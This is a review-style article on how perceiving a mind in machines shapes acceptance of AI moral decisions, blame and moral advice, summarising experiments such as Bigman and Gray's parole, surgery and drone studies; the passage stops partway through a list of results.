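# How perceived machine minds affect acceptance of AI moral judgments and the assignment of blame

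## What does it mean to see a mind in a machine?

Mind perception is the judgment that something has mental capacities, such as the ability to plan or to feel pain, whether or not it really has them. People make this judgment about infants, dogs, God and computers. Now that computer programs are used in decisions about prison, medical treatment and credit, psychologists want to know whether seeing a mind in a program affects how people react to those decisions.

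Suppose a parole service lets a program make its decisions, a case similar to ones psychologists have given research participants. The program reads a prisoner's file, predicts that he will not reoffend and orders his release. Two months later he attacks a neighbour. People who hear this story can judge whether a program should have been deciding parole at all. This is a judgment of permissibility, meaning how appropriate it is for a given decision-maker to make a given decision. They can also judge who is at fault besides the attacker. Candidates include the program itself, the official who worked with it (the operator), the service that put it into use (the deployer) and the company that built it (the developer).

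Whether people accept a program's moral decisions need not determine whom they blame when one goes wrong. One person may object to a program deciding parole even if it never errs. Another may be content to let it decide, yet fault the company for careless testing if a released prisoner attacks someone. Perceived mind could affect both judgments. A program that cannot think, or cannot feel anything for the prisoner, may seem unfit to decide, and a thing without thoughts may seem an odd target for blame. To test either idea, researchers need to measure how much mind people see in a machine, and what kind.

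### Thinking and feeling

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used an online survey about 13 characters to test researchers' long-held assumption that things simply have more or less mind. Seven of the characters were living humans, ranging from a fetus to the respondent and including a man in a persistent vegetative state. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot head from the late 1990s called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which was more capable of feeling pain. A total of 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, which covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

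The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. If the characters that rank high on hunger also rank high on fear, the two capacities probably belong to one underlying dimension. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, included 11 capacities, with hunger, fear and pain most closely tied to it. Agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself, included seven, led by self-control, morality and memory. Gray and colleagues' *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) defines fear as being capable of "feeling afraid or fearful" and morality as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". Agency in this sense differs from autonomy, which is how far a system sets its own goals and means without outside control.

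Respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that responds to social signals with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that respondents rated Kismet's agency between that of the chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl, but its experience about the same as the dead woman's. God also scored high on agency and low on experience.

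The survey also asked respondents which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated much more with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When respondents were asked which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to responsibility and experience to rights, and much of the later work on machines starts from this division. But the correlations are based on 13 data points, one per character, and only one character is a machine. The agency scale also includes the item on telling right from wrong, so some of its correlation with punishment is built in.

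Other psychologists doubt that there are only two dimensions. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, points out that several of the original items, including consciousness, belong almost equally to both, and that the agency items cover dissimilar capacities. Using a larger pool of capacities, he repeatedly found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and "reality interaction", which covers perceiving, remembering and communicating. Kara Weisman and colleagues had found three different dimensions in 2017, which they named body, heart and mind. The disagreement matters for a case like parole because people might readily grant that a program remembers a file and communicates a verdict but deny that it grasps an obligation, and a single agency score would average these judgments together. Most experiments on machines nevertheless use the two-dimensional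 scales.

### How people rate today's machines

In the broadest recent comparison, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the entities and rated them from 0 to 100, with two questions for each of four qualities: agency, experience, moral agency (the capacity to act rightly or wrongly) and moral patiency (the capacity to be wronged or treated well by others).

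| Quality | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy: 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 5 | Jennie: 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car: 55 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 | 95 |

ChatGPT ranked near the middle of the AI systems on agency, and its experience rating was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Every system scored well below a chimpanzee on agency, which seems lower than Kismet's place in 2007. The questions may explain much of the gap, because the 2025 agency score covered only planning and self-control, while the 2007 score also counted memory and communication, where a machine might be expected to do better. The 2007 respondents also compared characters in pairs, whereas those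 in 2025 rated each entity on an absolute scale.

Perceived mind and moral standing were only loosely related. Among the AI systems, a rating ten points higher on agency went with a moral agency rating about three points higher, and the difference for experience was nearly as large. Together, agency and experience explained 11% of the variation in moral agency. Cicero, for example, had the highest agency rating of the AI systems but beat only two of them on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the harm a system could do also affects its moral agency rating, which would fit the Tesla's high score. The link with experience is surprising given the 2007 division. Once agency was taken into account, experience still helped predict moral agency for the AI systems, but not for the other entities. The capacity that people are least willing to grant machines may therefore also affect how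 far they treat machines as moral agents.

These participants judged from a short description, but people who spend a lot of time with a chatbot see more of a mind in it. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 US users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai, who rated their own companions an average of 4.73 for agency and 3.38 for experience on seven-point scales, so even these users put experience below the midpoint. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Many had formed deep attachments to the chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. We can't tell from either survey whether companionship makes people see minds or whether people who see minds seek out companions.

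In a randomised trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B. Some of the resulting versions sought a relationship with the user, by simulating emotion and claiming lived experience, and others kept their distance. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. By the end, people with a relationship-seeking version rated AI 11 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on how conscious it seems. They also rated it 5 points higher on questions about whether it really is conscious and feels emotion, pleasure and pain, though most participants still thought AI is not conscious. In a parallel trial with a single conversation, belief that AI really is conscious did not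 shift.

Spending time with a chatbot is probably not enough by itself to make people see more of a mind in it. Hwang and colleagues also had companion users chat once a week with a plain bot built on GPT-4.1, and its experience rating barely changed, from 2.71 in the first week to 2.66 in the fourth. Users had only four conversations with the plain bot, compared with twenty with the companion, and there was no comparison group. Still, the result fits the view that a system's manner accounts for much of the mind people see in it. Developers choose that manner, so they have some control over how much mind the public sees in their products.

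### Wrongness, cause, blame and liability

The moral agency score in the 2025 comparison averages people's ratings of how wrong an entity's act would be if it harmed someone and of how much moral responsibility the entity would deserve for a bad outcome. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out blame, an important part of moral agency. Research on machines has to keep these judgments separate because people can rate a machine high on one and low on another.

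Wrongness is a property of the act. If the parole program keeps a man in prison because of his race, the decision is wrong regardless of who or what made it. Causal responsibility means having helped bring about the outcome, and it doesn't require a mind, so a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. The program's output helped cause the prisoner's release, and perhaps a typing error in his file did too. Blame is the judgment that a particular party is at fault for the harm. Liability is a legal duty to answer or pay for the harm, and it can fall on someone whom nobody blames, as when an employer has to pay for a driver's carelessness. Researchers often ask survey participants how "responsible" an AI is. Participants can take the word to mean either cause or fault, so two experiments may disagree only because their participants interpreted it differently.

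*A Theory of Blame* (2014), by Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, gives the most detailed account of how people come to blame someone. In its path model, an observer notices that an event has violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If lightning knocked down a prison wall, for example, the observer stops looking for someone to blame. If an agent did cause the event, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally.

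If a guard opened the gate on purpose, the observer considers the guard's reasons. A fire in the cell block would excuse the act, and a bribe would make it worse. If the guard left the gate unlocked by accident, there are no reasons to weigh, so the observer asks whether the guard had an obligation to prevent the escape and, if so, the capacity to foresee the danger and act on it. A guard who should have checked the lock and easily could have gets a lot of blame, while one who was unconscious at the time gets little.

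The company that built the parole program fits on the accidental branch. It did not intend the attack, but it had a duty to test its product and presumably the means to do so. The program is harder to place. It helped cause the release, but an observer who sees no agency in it will find no intention or reasons to evaluate, and may doubt that a program can have obligations. An observer who does see agency can continue through the model's remaining steps. On this model, perceived agency should matter at nearly every step after causation, while perceived experience has no step of its own. If experience turns out to affect how people blame machines, the model would need an addition, perhaps that people want a blamed party to be able to feel guilt.

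### Measuring a perceived mind and changing it

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge short written scenarios that differ in only one detail. Researchers randomly assign each person a version, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a reliable difference between their answers should come from that detail.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested how descriptions of an AI's autonomy and feelings affect how much mind people see in it. The participants, all US adults, read about Corion, a fictional artificial assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In one experiment, with 254 people, half read that Corion can turn itself on and choose its own goals, and half read that it cannot. In another, with 256 people, participants read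 either that Corion had moods and sensations, such as intense pleasure from a cool breeze, or that it had none. Everyone then read the same account of Corion's day at work and rated its mind from 0 to 100. The description of autonomy raised the ratings by about 28 points and the description of feeling by about 45. These two experiments appear to predate ChatGPT, but in two larger ones that followed, with 741 and 1,451 people, feeling again affected perceived mind more than autonomy did. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale, whose wording includes "having feelings".

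The research on the 14 AI systems, by contrast, measured perceived mind without changing it. People who saw more mind in a system also treated it more as a moral agent, but treating it as a moral agent could have led them to see more mind in it. For example, someone who already blames a self-driving car for crashes may attribute a mind to it that fits that blame. Something else, such as a humanlike face, could also raise both ratings. Measuring perceived mind cannot separate these possibilities. Changing it at random can at least show that perceived mind, or something that changed along with it, makes a difference.

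Describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its capacity to feel by about 30 points, even though the description never mentioned feelings. Describing its feelings raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points. These side effects became much smaller in the later experiments, when Pauketat and colleagues told every reader about both qualities. An experimenter who describes only one quality may therefore credit it with an effect caused by the other.

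Describing a machine as having a mind may also fail to change how people perceive it. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) told 46 people that a Replika companion named Jackie had either a "deep mind and emotion" or neither, then let them chat with it for 15 minutes. On a seven-point scale, experience ratings rose by 0.11 points in one group and fell by 0.22 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. Unlike Corion, a real chatbot can contradict its description in any reply.

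In many experiments on acceptance and blame, researchers vary something other than perceived mind, such as whether a human or a computer makes the decision, and also measure perceived mind. They then use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passes through perceived mind. Random assignment lets them attribute differences between the human and computer conditions to who made the decision, but it does not determine how much mind each participant perceives. Some participants may have rated the computer's mind low because they already disliked the idea of a computer deciding.

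## Do people reject machine moral decisions because machines seem to lack minds?

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine numbered studies that tested whether people object to machines making moral decisions, and whether seeing too little mind in a machine explains the objection. Bigman and Gray also repeated one study with a changed description and added another about a human officer. The participants were adults in the United States and Canada who did the studies for small payments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. The work was published more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and participants judged fictional computers that issue decisions, which are unlike modern chatbots.

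The main measure was permissibility. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for the human or machine to make the decisions, that the human or machine should be the one to make them, and that the human or machine should be forbidden from making them. The permissibility score is the average of the three ratings, with the last one reversed.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

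In the driving study, all participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and the other half read that an autonomous computer program would. In the parole study, the decision-maker was either a state committee (legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives) or CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making".

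Neither scenario includes an outcome, so participants may have objected to the machine because they expected it to decide badly. Bigman and Gray therefore wrote scenarios in which the human and the machine make the same decision with the same result. In one, a car has hit a boy named Jason and damaged his spinal cord. Surgery could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. Jason dies in Study 3 and recovers in Study 6.

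In the military scenario, a US drone spots a man in a crowded Baghdad suburb who matches the description of a terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire. In Study 4, the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. In Study 5, half the participants read that version, and the other half read that the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians.

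| Study | Decision and outcome | Participants | Machine | Human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving, no outcome given | 242 | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Parole, no outcome given | 241 | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Surgery, the boy dies | 240 | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Drone strike, four children die | 242 | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| 4, repeated | The same | 243 | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
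| 5 | Drone strike, good or bad outcome | 485 | 1.90 | 3.53 | about 1.5 |
| 6 | Surgery, the boy recovers | 239 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The figure for Study 5 is calculated from its published means and standard deviations. Bigman and Gray excluded between one and 26 people from each study for failing questions about what they had just read.

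People rated the machine lower than the human every time, even when its decision turned out well. In Study 5, a successful strike raised the average permissibility rating across both deciders from 2.37 to 3.08, but it did not reliably change the gap between them. HealthComp scored 2.71 when the operation healed the boy, slightly below Dr. Jones's 2.81 when it killed him. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different samples, and the people who read about the fatal operation also read that the doctor was compassionate.

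People objected even when the outcomes were good, so they weren't objecting only because they pictured a disaster. They may still have doubted the machine's reliability, because a computer can get one decision right and still go wrong too often, and none of these participants learned its error rate. The studies also can't show that people object specifically to machines making moral decisions, because every scenario involved one. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people might be just as averse to machines making other kinds of decisions.

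### How much of the gap passes through perceived mind

Participants in the parole study also rated the decision-maker on 12 mental capacities, including foresight, pain and guilt. The committee averaged 3.88 for agency (the ability to think) and 3.70 for experience (the ability to feel). The computer, CompNet, averaged 2.73 and 1.20, so participants credited it with some ability to think but almost none to feel.

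Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the permissibility gap was explained by perceived agency and how much by perceived experience. They coded the computer as 1 and the committee as −1, two units apart, so each coefficient is half the gap between the averages. The permissibility gap of 1.62 points becomes a total effect of −0.80, allowing for rounding, and the gaps in perceived mind become −0.57 for agency and −1.25 for experience.

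The analysis also needs to know how permissibility varies with perceived mind among people who read about the same decider. Some saw more agency in CompNet than others did, and they tended to find it more acceptable. Working back from the published figures, each extra point of agency went with about 0.68 points more permissibility, and each extra point of experience with only about 0.07. Multiplying these by the gaps in perceived mind splits the total effect into three parts:

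- through agency: −0.57 × 0.68 ≈ −0.39
- through experience: −1.25 × 0.07 ≈ −0.09
- left over: −0.80 + 0.39 + 0.09 = −0.32

On the original five-point scale, agency would account for 0.78 points of the gap, experience for 0.18, and factors other than perceived mind for 0.64. CompNet's very large deficit in experience accounts for little of the gap because permissibility barely rose with experience when agency was held constant.

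The other studies split differently. Their participants rated only six capacities, three for each dimension.

| Study | Participants read that the machine lacks compassion | Total effect | Through agency | Through experience | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, parole | No | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| 3, fatal surgery | Yes | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.37 | +0.16 |
| 4, failed strike | Yes | −0.64 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
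| 4, repeated | No | −0.56 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| 5, both strikes | Yes | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| 6, successful surgery | No | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.18 | +0.15 |

Some rows differ from their total by 0.01 because of rounding, and the total for the repeated Study 4 was calculated from its means. The remainder differs reliably from zero only for parole and for Study 5. It is positive in the two surgery studies, but this is not reliable evidence that people would slightly prefer the computer if it seemed to have the doctor's mind. The part of the effect that works through perceived experience is reliable in every study except the one about the successful surgery.

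Experience is the stronger factor in four of the six analyses and agency in two, perhaps partly because of how the studies were worded. In Studies 3, 4 and 5, participants read that the computer had a great capacity for rational thinking but was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while the human had plenty of both. This description draws attention to feeling and plays down any difference in thinking. Experience is the stronger factor in all three of these studies, but in only one of the three without the description.

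Study 4 and its repeat give the best comparison because only the description changed. Without it, the part of the effect that ran through experience fell from 0.43 to 0.27, and the part that ran through agency rose from 0.10 to 0.21. The description therefore probably inflated the role of experience, but it can't have created that role, since the part that ran through experience was still slightly larger. However, the two versions went to separate samples at separate times, and the margins of error overlap.

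The parole figures may contain a mistake. In the other five analyses, the estimate for experience is always less certain than the one for agency, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.07 to 0.17 for experience and 0.04 to 0.08 for agency. This makes sense because people rate humans and machines so differently on experience that its effect is hard to separate from the effect of simply being a machine. For parole the pattern is reversed, with printed standard errors of 0.13 for agency and 0.04 for experience, so the paper may have swapped the two results. If it did, experience leads in five of the six analyses, and the description of compassion explains less than it first seems to.

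### What the mediation analyses cannot establish

These figures don't show that a lack of perceived mind causes people to reject the machine, because the experiment randomized only who made the decision. A human and a machine differ in many ways besides perceived mind. A parole committee has legal authority, can explain its reasons to a prisoner and can answer for its mistakes. It has several members, some of whom represent the community, while CompNet is a single computer. People are also used to committees deciding parole. If participants who care a lot about accountability also rate the computer low on mind, the analysis will attribute to perceived mind an effect that is really due to accountability. The parole scenario also mentioned the convict's remorse and the "emotional testimony of the victims", which might make a computer look unsuited to this decision in particular.

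Participants in the surgery and drone studies rated permissibility before mind, which adds to the risk that dislike of the computer lowered its mind ratings. Study 5 gives some direct evidence that the result of a decision affects how much mind people see in the decider. People who read about the successful strike gave the decider an average mind rating of 2.89, compared with 2.56 among those who read about the dead children, although the descriptions of the deciders were identical. People may have inferred good thinking from a good result, or they may have approved of the decider and rated it more generously.

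*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports evidence from a set of driving experiments that supports the same conclusion. Participants saw more moral agency in human drivers than in AI, but the decision affected their perception more than whether a human or an AI made it. They saw more moral agency in a driver, human or AI, that sacrificed a minority to save the majority. When both the human and the AI saved the person in the car even though more people died as a result, the difference in perceived moral agency disappeared.

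To avoid these problems, researchers have to change perceived mind itself, as Bigman and Gray did for a human being. In their extra study, 485 people read about Colonel Jones ordering a risky drone strike. He was randomly described as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. High agency raised the permissibility of his deciding from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. Both dimensions therefore affect who people think should make a moral decision, at least when all the candidates are human. But people may hold a lack of compassion against a computer less than against an officer, because most already expect it of a computer. They expect an officer to have compassion, and one without it may seem disturbed or dangerous.

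### A warmer voice, a human in charge and a better record

In Bigman and Gray's Study 8, making a machine seem more capable of experience did not reliably raise permissibility ratings. After reading about the boy's surgery, 240 people heard HealthComp speak in either an expressionless computer voice that said it had no emotions or an expressive voice that said it could experience them. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility was 2.43 with it and 2.29 without it, a difference well within chance.

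The study's mediation analysis estimates that the expressive voice raised permissibility by 0.16 through agency and 0.12 through experience, and lowered it by 0.21 in some other way, for a net effect of 0.07 (half of the 0.14-point gap). Bigman and Gray suggest that the machine's apparent feelings made it more acceptable but also made people uneasy, as machines that seem almost human often do. This is possible, but the analysis would give the same result if perceived mind had no effect on acceptance. People who like HealthComp may rate it highly on both mind and permissibility. If this correlation is treated as causal, a rise in perceived mind should raise permissibility. When permissibility does not rise, the shortfall appears in the analysis as a negative effect from some other source.

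The test was also fairly weak. A rating of 1.95 out of 5 means people thought the machine could hardly feel, so the test didn't show how they would judge a machine whose feelings they found convincing. The voice also seems to have affected perceived agency as well as perceived experience, because agency accounted for part of the estimated effect. Similarly, descriptions of feeling made the fictional assistant Corion seem more autonomous.

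Leaving the final decision to a human made much more difference. In Study 7, 100 people chose who should decide on the boy's surgery:

- HealthComp alone: 4
- Dr. Jones alone: 32
- Dr. Jones, after a recommendation from HealthComp: 64

Two-thirds of the participants wanted the computer involved in some way, but hardly anyone wanted it to decide. Participants chose among arrangements rather than rating how permissible each one was, and they had no option in which the computer decides and a doctor can overrule it. The study therefore can't show how much human control people want. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment registered for May 2026, addresses this question. Under its design, about 1,500 US adults consider AI judges or autonomous weapons that either act alone or work under human oversight, and say what improvements in performance, equal treatment or cost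 would make them accept the AI.

Study 9 tested whether greater expertise would persuade people to accept a machine's decisions, and the result depended on how Bigman and Gray asked the question. They first had 201 people choose between a doctor, Dr. Jones, and a computer, HealthComp. When each had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of people chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. Most people therefore picked the more accurate computer even though the scenario gave them no reason to think it could feel, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rule out any machine without a full mind.

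In the other version, 482 people each rated a single decider with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. The success rate had no detectable effect on their ratings. Across both rates, HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr. Jones averaged 2.94. Even the computer with a 95% success rate averaged only 2.63, compared with 2.94 for the doctor with a 75% rate, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

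Bigman and Gray think the side-by-side choice makes the computer's advantage more noticeable. That may be right, but participants who rated a single decider also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they too could make a comparison with the 95%. Part of the difference may come from what people were asked to judge. When choosing between two deciders, people are likely to consider which one has the better chance of saving the boy. When rating permissibility, they judge whether the decider should be making the decision at all, and someone can think a computer shouldn't but still choose it over a decider that gives the boy a worse chance of survival. Outside the laboratory, a patient or prisoner usually faces one decider and rarely sees its record next to another's. The separate ratings may therefore be the better guide to how people react when an institution announces that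 a computer will decide.

### Self-driving cars with minds

Making machines seem to have more of a mind may still help people accept them, even though the expressive voice failed. April Young and Andrew Monroe found some evidence for this in three studies of self-driving cars, reported in a paper whose abstract appears in Lewis's (2019) research digest, *Bad to the bone*. The studies used sacrificial dilemmas, in which a car must harm someone to save someone else. People judged the car less moral, less trustworthy and more blameworthy than a human driver who made the same decision, but the difference was smaller among people who saw the car as having a humanlike mind.

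That result is a correlation, open to the same doubts as Bigman and Gray's mediation analyses, but Young and Monroe then described the car's decision-making in mental terms to some participants and in mechanical terms to others. The mental description increased trust, made the car seem more moral, and reduced anger and blame. The third study replicated these findings, and participants who saw more mind in the car were also more willing to buy it or ride in it.

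Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than anything in Bigman and Gray's comparisons between humans and machines. But it may not be evidence about the same thing, because trusting a car and thinking it acted morally are different from thinking a car should make moral decisions. Willingness to ride comes closer to acceptance, but the abstract reports only that perceived mind predicted it.

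Young and Monroe may have succeeded where the expressive voice failed because they described how the car reaches its decisions, while HealthComp talked about its own emotions. People may find it easier to dismiss a machine's claims about its feelings than a narrator's account of how the machine thinks. The results may also differ because people want different things from a car in an emergency than from whoever decides on a child's surgery.

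*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), a study from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, partly supports this explanation. In the study, 360 people judged 24 accidents in which a vehicle had to kill either the person inside it or one or more pedestrians. On a six-point scale from very reprehensible to very justifiable, the actions of human drivers averaged 3.64 and those of self-driving cars 3.18. People judged human drivers more favourably whether the occupant or pedestrians died, and they judged both kinds of driver more favourably for sparing more lives.

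In a second experiment, with 755 people, a third group read about a self-driving car with an intelligent driving system called Alina, and the text then referred to the car only by that name. The actions' average ratings were 3.39 for the human driver, 3.11 for Alina and 2.86 for the ordinary self-driving car, so naming the car nearly halved the difference between human and machine. It's unclear whether perceived mind explains this, because a name can also make a machine seem more familiar or likeable, and participants didn't rate how well Alina could think or feel.

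*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) reports an experiment that seems to contradict Bigman and Gray. In it, 195 people judged what a human or an AI did in a moral dilemma. They rated the AI lower for morality, with an average of 53 compared with 62 for the human, but there was no reliable difference in permissibility. Different wording may explain the conflict. Bigman and Gray's participants rated whether the machine should be the one to decide. If the people in this experiment were rating whether the action itself was permissible, both results could be right, because someone can agree with a computer's decision and still think a human should have made it.

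### When a machine applies rules that people have made

In all of these studies, the machine has to resolve a hard moral question. When a machine instead checks that people follow moral rules they have already agreed on, the preference for humans may shrink or even reverse. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this role, run when chatbots were already familiar. In the first, 259 people read about a shoe company that wanted its manufacturing to be ethical and had either one of its executives or a self-learning AI called Evalu8 check compliance. Intentions to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. A second experiment, in which 396 Australian students considered milk and T-shirts, gave similar results.

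The third experiment allows a closer comparison with Bigman and Gray, because Nyilasy and colleagues adapted Bigman and Gray's questions about appropriateness. They combined the answers with people's willingness to use a bank where either an AI or a human was responsible for ethical compliance. The AI scored 5.24 on this combined measure and the human 4.21, the reverse of what Bigman and Gray had found for life-and-death decisions. The AI also scored higher when they analysed appropriateness separately. Participants suspected the human of more ulterior motives than the AI (4.36 against 3.02), and a mediation analysis attributed part of the AI's advantage to this difference.

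These comparisons give the AI an advantage because participants read that the company paid its executives according to its profits, an obvious reason to suspect a human checker. An independent inspector might have done better. Still, the results suggest that a machine's lack of desires can count in its favour when people worry about corruption. On this view, experience includes some capacities that make a decision-maker more humane and others, such as wanting money or status, that make it less trustworthy.

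Nyilasy and colleagues then put their mediation result to a harder test, of a kind rare in this literature. They predicted that if people prefer the AI because it seems to have fewer ulterior motives, giving both deciders bad motives would remove its advantage. In the fourth experiment, with 601 people, half read that the AI or human had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. This sharply lowered intentions to buy, but the AI kept its lead, which was 0.30 points with the damaging information and 0.32 without it.

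The result doesn't refute their explanation, because people who read the damaging information still suspected the human of worse motives than the AI (5.34 against 4.84), so the experiment didn't make the suspected motives equal. But when Nyilasy and colleagues reran the mediation analysis on the same data, they again found a significant indirect effect through motives. A mediation analysis can therefore give the predicted result even when an experiment that changes the mediator does not. This is a reason for caution about Bigman and Gray's splits, because nobody has changed a machine's perceived mind enough to check them.

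In their fifth experiment, 302 US residents rated whether an AI or a human named Everett would lead to more ethical outcomes in a clothing company's treatment of its workers, from 0 (strong preference for the human) to 100 (strong preference for the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. In explaining their answers, 35% of the first group and 18% of the second mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, while 33% and 52% mentioned the idea that moral decisions need human emotion or judgment. When the alternative was not a profit-seeking executive, people no longer preferred the AI even for applying rules, though their average rating was close to the midpoint.

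## When do people accept moral advice from an AI?

In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, most people wanted the computer to make a recommendation and the doctor to make the decision. Anyone who asks a chatbot a moral question has a similar arrangement. If a woman asks whether to lend money to a brother who never pays it back, for example, she still makes the decision after the chatbot answers.

She could accept the answer by thinking it is good advice, by trusting the chatbot and being willing to ask it about other problems, or by changing her mind about the loan. These reactions don't always go together. In recent experiments, people often preferred an AI's moral answers when they didn't know who had written them, yet they trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice. Labeling the adviser "AI" or "human" made no detectable difference to whether people changed their minds.

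Few of these researchers measured how much agency or experience people saw in the AI. Without such a measure, a study can't show that perceived mind drove acceptance. It may still show that people accept advice from a source they probably don't see as having much of a mind.

### Rating answers from an unknown source

Alan Turing proposed that a computer passes a test of intelligence if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Later researchers suggested a moral version, with questions about right and wrong. A computer could fail that test by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so they also suggested asking judges which answers are more moral. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues used both tests in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024).

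The study used ten short scenarios. Five involved harm, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students in an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters picked the best student answers. GPT-4, then the strongest model behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. A representative sample of 286 US adults then compared the two answers to each question on ten qualities, with no hint that a computer had written any of them.

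GPT-4 scored higher than the student on seven of the ten measures. For intelligence, participants chose its answer in an average of 2.96 more of the ten scenarios than they chose the student's. The lead was 2.40 for rationality, 2.10 for agreement, 1.54 for trustworthiness and 1.17 for virtue. Compassion, emotionality and bias showed no reliable difference. Although intelligence and compassion sound like agency and experience, the ratings don't measure how much mind people saw in a machine, because only seven participants guessed that some of the answers weren't written by a human.

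Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. Between 58% and 82% answered correctly, depending on the scenario. Many said they recognized the computer's answer by its word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style also explains GPT-4's high ratings.

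The same participants were not very willing to seek moral advice from a chatbot, averaging 2.38 on a willingness scale from 1 to 5. They had just preferred a chatbot's moral answers to a person's, but they did not know that a chatbot had written them.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, chose a harder comparison than undergraduates. They compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the 900 people who rated advice on 50 dilemmas found GPT-4o's slightly more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. These raters didn't know the source either, so their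 ratings can't show whether a machine's apparent mind affects acceptance.

### Learning that the advice comes from an AI

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's, but they told some participants who had written each piece. They point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of the earlier comparison's columns in training, so they used only columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate, which makes style a less likely explanation for any preference.

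In a pilot study from autumn 2023, people who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 57% of the time. The pilot included a small panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, who chose it 55.5% of the time, a result that could easily be due to chance. In the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to one of three groups:

- People who saw only the dilemmas preferred to get advice from an AI in 27.4% of cases.
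- People who saw both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases.
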